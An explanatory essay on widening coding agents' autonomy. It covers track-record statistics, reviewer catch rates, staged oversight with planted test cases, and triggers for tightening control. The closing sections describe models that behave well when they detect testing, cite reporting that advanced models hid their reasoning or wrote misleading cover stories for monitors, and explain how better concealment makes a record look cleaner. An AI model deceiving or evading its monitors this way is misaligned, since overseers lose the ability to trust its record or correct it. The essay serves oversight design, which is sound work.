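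Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980 as a warning. American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. Those people had independent evidence to check, but a user who sees only "python3 setup.py" has none.

### What developers want before they let go

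In a survey, Wu and colleagues asked developers an open question about what would make them grant agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 answers into four categories. An answer could fall into more than one category.

| What the agent should be | Share of answers | What developers meant |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 66% | Gets the work right, checks it, and fits it to the project |
| Observable | 35% | Shows what it does and why, and asks instead of guessing |
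| Bounded | 34% | Works within permissions and protects sensitive data |
| Reversible | 19% | Lets people roll back its mistakes or limit the damage |

59% of the answers mentioned at least one of the last three. One developer would give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily create "a large, silent failure".

Developers also answered a second question, about the one thing they would fix or add. Among the 90 who answered both, about as many mentioned reliability when asked about autonomy (64%) as when asked for one change (61%). But 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy and only 12% when asked for one change. For observability, the figures were 28% and 14%. These gaps may partly reflect that the second question allowed only one wish. Still, people seem to want somewhat different things from an agent they work beside than from one they leave alone.

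The four conditions also reduce risk in different ways. Reliability makes a harmful action less likely. Limits and the ability to undo actions reduce the damage when one happens anyway, and a readable record of the agent's actions makes somebody more likely to notice it. These differences matter because a company can demonstrate reliability only up to a point.

### How much a clean record proves

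Suppose each of an agent's actions independently has the same small probability p of being harmful. The chance that n actions are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if people check n actions and find no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. For example, a record of 3,000 harmless actions supports the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are harmful.

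Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review for such specialists, the rule also applies to subgroups, such as age groups. For an agent, 3,000 harmless actions are weak evidence about deletions if only 60 of them were deletions. The bound on the rate of harmful deletions is then 1 in 20. The true rate may be far lower, because the bound is only the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well.

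The rule assumes that the people who check would notice any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was whenever a study reports no adverse events. If reviewers catch only a share r of harmful actions, each action has a probability of r·p of showing up as harmful, and the bound becomes 3/(r·n). (Disease-control programmes make a similar correction for imperfect tests. The formula in *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* also allows for false alarms, which a company can remove here by investigating each one.)

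| Catch rate | Bound after 3,000 actions with no harm found | Actions needed to support "below 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 89% (auto mode in the tester experiment) | 1 in 890 | 3,400 |
| 13.6% (the testers) | 1 in 136 | 22,000 |
| 5% (the testers after 50 or more prompts) | 1 in 50 | 60,000 |

If reviewers are like Anthropic's testers, an agent whose record seems to show a harm rate below 1 in 1,000 could have a true rate more than seven times as high.

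No feasible track record can rule out rare, severe harm. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance per action of destroying a customer database. It has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 actions without destroying one. If it then takes 20,000 actions a month without review, it will destroy about two databases a month on average. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in a million, reviewers who never miss an error would have to check 3 million actions and find no failures. At 33 seconds each, that is 27,500 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person.

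A longer record doesn't remove this problem if the agent's workload grows with it. For a record of any length, the bound allows for three harmful actions in the next stretch of the same length, or 22 if reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions. An operator can tolerate three badly formatted files but not three leaks of customer data.

Assuming that actions are independent usually makes the record look better than it is. An agent's understanding of a request may determine whether all its later steps go right or wrong. If 3,000 actions come from 60 sessions, and each session goes either well or badly as a whole, the company has only 60 observations. It can claim only that fewer than 1 session in 20 goes badly.

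Engineers who assess software for nuclear plants face the same difficulty. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming that tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software may be very likely to pass a long series of tests even though its probability of failure is undesirably high. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), finds that a record without failures can even give assessors less confidence than a record with a few. One possible explanation is that the tests in a perfect run may keep repeating the same easy case. A company should therefore spread its checks over many users, projects and kinds of request, and count sessions as well as actions.

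### A procedure for widening an agent's freedom

A company can still relax supervision based on records where mistakes are frequent enough to measure and minor enough to recover from. The steps below combine earned autonomy with the error rates from earlier experiments. No published trial appears to have tested them together.

1. Start with a person who reviews every action that changes something, and keep a log of the actions, the decisions and any harm that comes to light later.
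2. Sort the actions into classes by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do.
3. Plant test cases among the real requests to measure what share of harmful actions the reviewers catch.
4. Relax one class at a time, beginning with reversible actions that can do little damage, and only when the corrected record supports a limit that the company chose in advance.
5. In a relaxed class, audit everything that an automated check flags, plus a random sample of the rest.
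6. Return to closer supervision as soon as one of a few triggers occurs. The company should set these in advance too.

The limit in the fourth step depends on how much damage a harmful action would do and how much effort a review takes, as in the cost-benefit rule. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions may run freely, because individual developers differ so much in what they allow. A shared decision also makes the record more useful, since everyone's sessions then count towards the same total.

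The planted cases can follow the design of Anthropic's tester experiment. They should be rare, because reviewers who often see bad requests will be more alert than in ordinary work. Some should come late in the day, when attention is lower. Some should be as subtle as the mistakes agents usually make, such as deleting slightly more than the user asked for.

If a company relaxes oversight of one type of action at a time, it can find out which change caused a problem. If it relaxes oversight of file edits and customer emails in the same week and complaints rise, it has to investigate both.

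### A worked example

A hypothetical company has a coding agent that takes 20,000 actions a month. Most of these actions only read files, and fixed permissions prevent the agent from accessing password files. The company will relax supervision of a class of actions once the record supports a harm rate below 1 in 1,000 for that class.

In the first month, the company plants 40 test cases, and the reviewers catch 30, or 75%. With only 40 cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. To be cautious, the company uses 60%, so it needs 3/(0.6 × 0.001) = 5,000 checked actions in a class with no harm found.

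The agent edits 5,000 project files a month, so these edits qualify after one month if the reviewers find nothing. It makes 1,000 reversible changes a month to shared systems, such as uploading a new branch, and these qualify after five months. It takes only 100 irreversible actions a month, such as deleting data or emailing customers. These would need 50 months, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would be too high for many of them anyway. The company keeps requiring a person's approval for these actions, or removes the agent's ability to take them.

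After the company relaxes oversight of a class of actions, it audits the 2% of actions that its automated check flags and a random sample of 200 others. It also samples 100 of the actions that only read files.

| Class of action | Actions per month | People review in month 1 | In months 2–5 | From month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 13,900 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Editing project files | 5,000 | 5,000 | 300 | 300 |
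| Reversible changes to shared systems | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 220 |
| Irreversible actions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 20,000 | 6,200 | 1,500 | 720 |
| Hours, at 33 seconds each | | 57 | 14 | 7 |

The first month is the hardest for reviewers. Even if six people share the work over 20 working days, each has to review about 52 actions a day, and Anthropic's testers caught very little after about that many. The company could spread this stage over two months by giving the agent half as much work. By the sixth month, people spend about an eighth as much time on reviews as in the first, and they give each irreversible action more attention.

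The random samples are necessary because the automated check flags only the kinds of harm it can recognise. Sampling each class separately also matters, because a random 200 of all 20,000 actions would include about 139 that only read files and only about one that is irreversible.

A sample of 200 would probably reveal a sharp rise in the harm rate. If the rate among unflagged edits rose to 1 in 50, reviewers with a 60% catch rate would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one harmful edit that month. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, they would have only an 11% chance. The company therefore has to accept that up to about five harmful edits a month may go unnoticed at first, which is reasonable only because version control can usually restore the files.

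### When to tighten

Triggers work best when they are simple enough that nobody has to argue about them after an incident. For the company in the example, they might be:

- One serious harm in any class returns that class to full review immediately.
- One minor harm in a monthly sample doubles the next sample, and two return the class to full review.
- If reviewers' catch rate on planted cases falls below 60%, the company shortens their shifts and recalculates every bound that relied on the old rate.
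- If the automated check blocks the agent repeatedly in one session, that session returns to manual approval, as already happens in Claude Code.

Two minor harms in a sample of 200 would be strong evidence of a change. If the harm rate were still 1 in 1,000, chance would produce two or more in fewer than 2% of months.

Finding a harm also increases the amount of checking needed before the agent can regain its freedom. If reviewers make no mistakes and actions are independent, a company needs about 4,700 checked actions to support a harm rate below 1 in 1,000 when it has found one harm, compared with 3,000 when it has found none. In the more cautious analysis by Salako and Zhao, each additional failure also requires significantly more testing. If the company changes the agent to fix the problem, the count should start again from zero, because the old record is for a different version of the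 agent.

A company can tighten control over an agent by withdrawing a credential, turning off network access or limiting the agent to a copy of the data until someone understands what went wrong. Sending reviewers more approval requests helps little if they miss most dangerous actions.

### What voids a record

The 3/n rule assumes that the agent's future work will resemble its past work. The most obvious exception is a new model, which may be better on average and still fail in ways the old one never did. If the provider replaces its model every four months, the company in the example will never complete the five-month record it needs for shared systems. The company could keep using an older version for longer, or rely on undo and access limits for this class instead of a record.

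A new tool lets an agent take actions for which it has no track record, and it can also make existing actions more dangerous. An agent that reads customer files can do little harm with them until it can also send email. Mitchell and colleagues warn that individually safe operations can combine in harmful ways that are hard to prevent. The company therefore has to reconsider its existing classes of actions whenever it adds a tool.

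A new setting has much the same effect. Thousands of harmless deletions in a test database are weak evidence that an agent will be safe in a live one, where other people's work depends on the data and there may be no backup. An agent that stores memories from earlier jobs or rewrites its own instructions can also gradually become different from the one people reviewed, even if nobody installs anything new. The Singapore Consensus says that risk assessments should treat self-improving agents as systems that keep changing.

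An agent's record is also a poor guide to how it will handle attackers. The rule assumes that harmful situations arise by chance, but an attacker looks for a situation the agent handles badly and then repeats it. A year of harmless work on ordinary web pages puts no upper limit on how often the agent will obey a page written to deceive it. Companies need separate attack tests to measure that, and the results, such as auto mode's 7% miss rate against artificial attacks, don't carry over to ordinary use either.

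### Models that notice the test

The most troubling case is an agent that behaves well because it has detected that someone is testing it. Its record may be accurate for every action that people checked, but we can't learn from it what the agent does when it believes nobody is checking, and collecting more of the same evidence doesn't help. It is better to audit ordinary work afterwards than to run a special test, because the agent has less to detect if nothing indicates in advance which sessions people will read. But an audit comes too late to prevent irreversible actions.

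Recent reporting suggests that this concern is more than theoretical. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. They say that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, and that the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

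Some sources think researchers can fix the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost. Both companies also use such models themselves, so even before a release they have to decide how much freedom to give the models.

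The article relies largely on anonymous accounts and gives no error rates, so it can't show how often these models deceive people or how many employees share the concern. It does give a reason to doubt that a good record with today's models will carry over to their successors. If a model is better at hiding harmful actions, reviewers catch fewer of them and its record looks cleaner.

Suppose an old model attempts 10 harmful actions a month and reviewers catch 6 of them. Its successor also attempts 10 a month, but hides them so well that reviewers catch only one every two months. The number of harms found falls by more than 90%, and a company that sets supervision by that number will give the new model more freedom although it is no safer. The planted cases may not reveal the change, because people wrote them to resemble the old model's mistakes.

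A company that adopts a much more capable model should therefore discard both the old record and the old catch rate. It can ask specialists, or another capable model, to write harder test cases that include deliberate concealment. Until reviewers have shown they can catch these, it is safer to keep the credentials for irreversible actions out of the agent's reach, since that limit works even if the agent deceives the reviewers.
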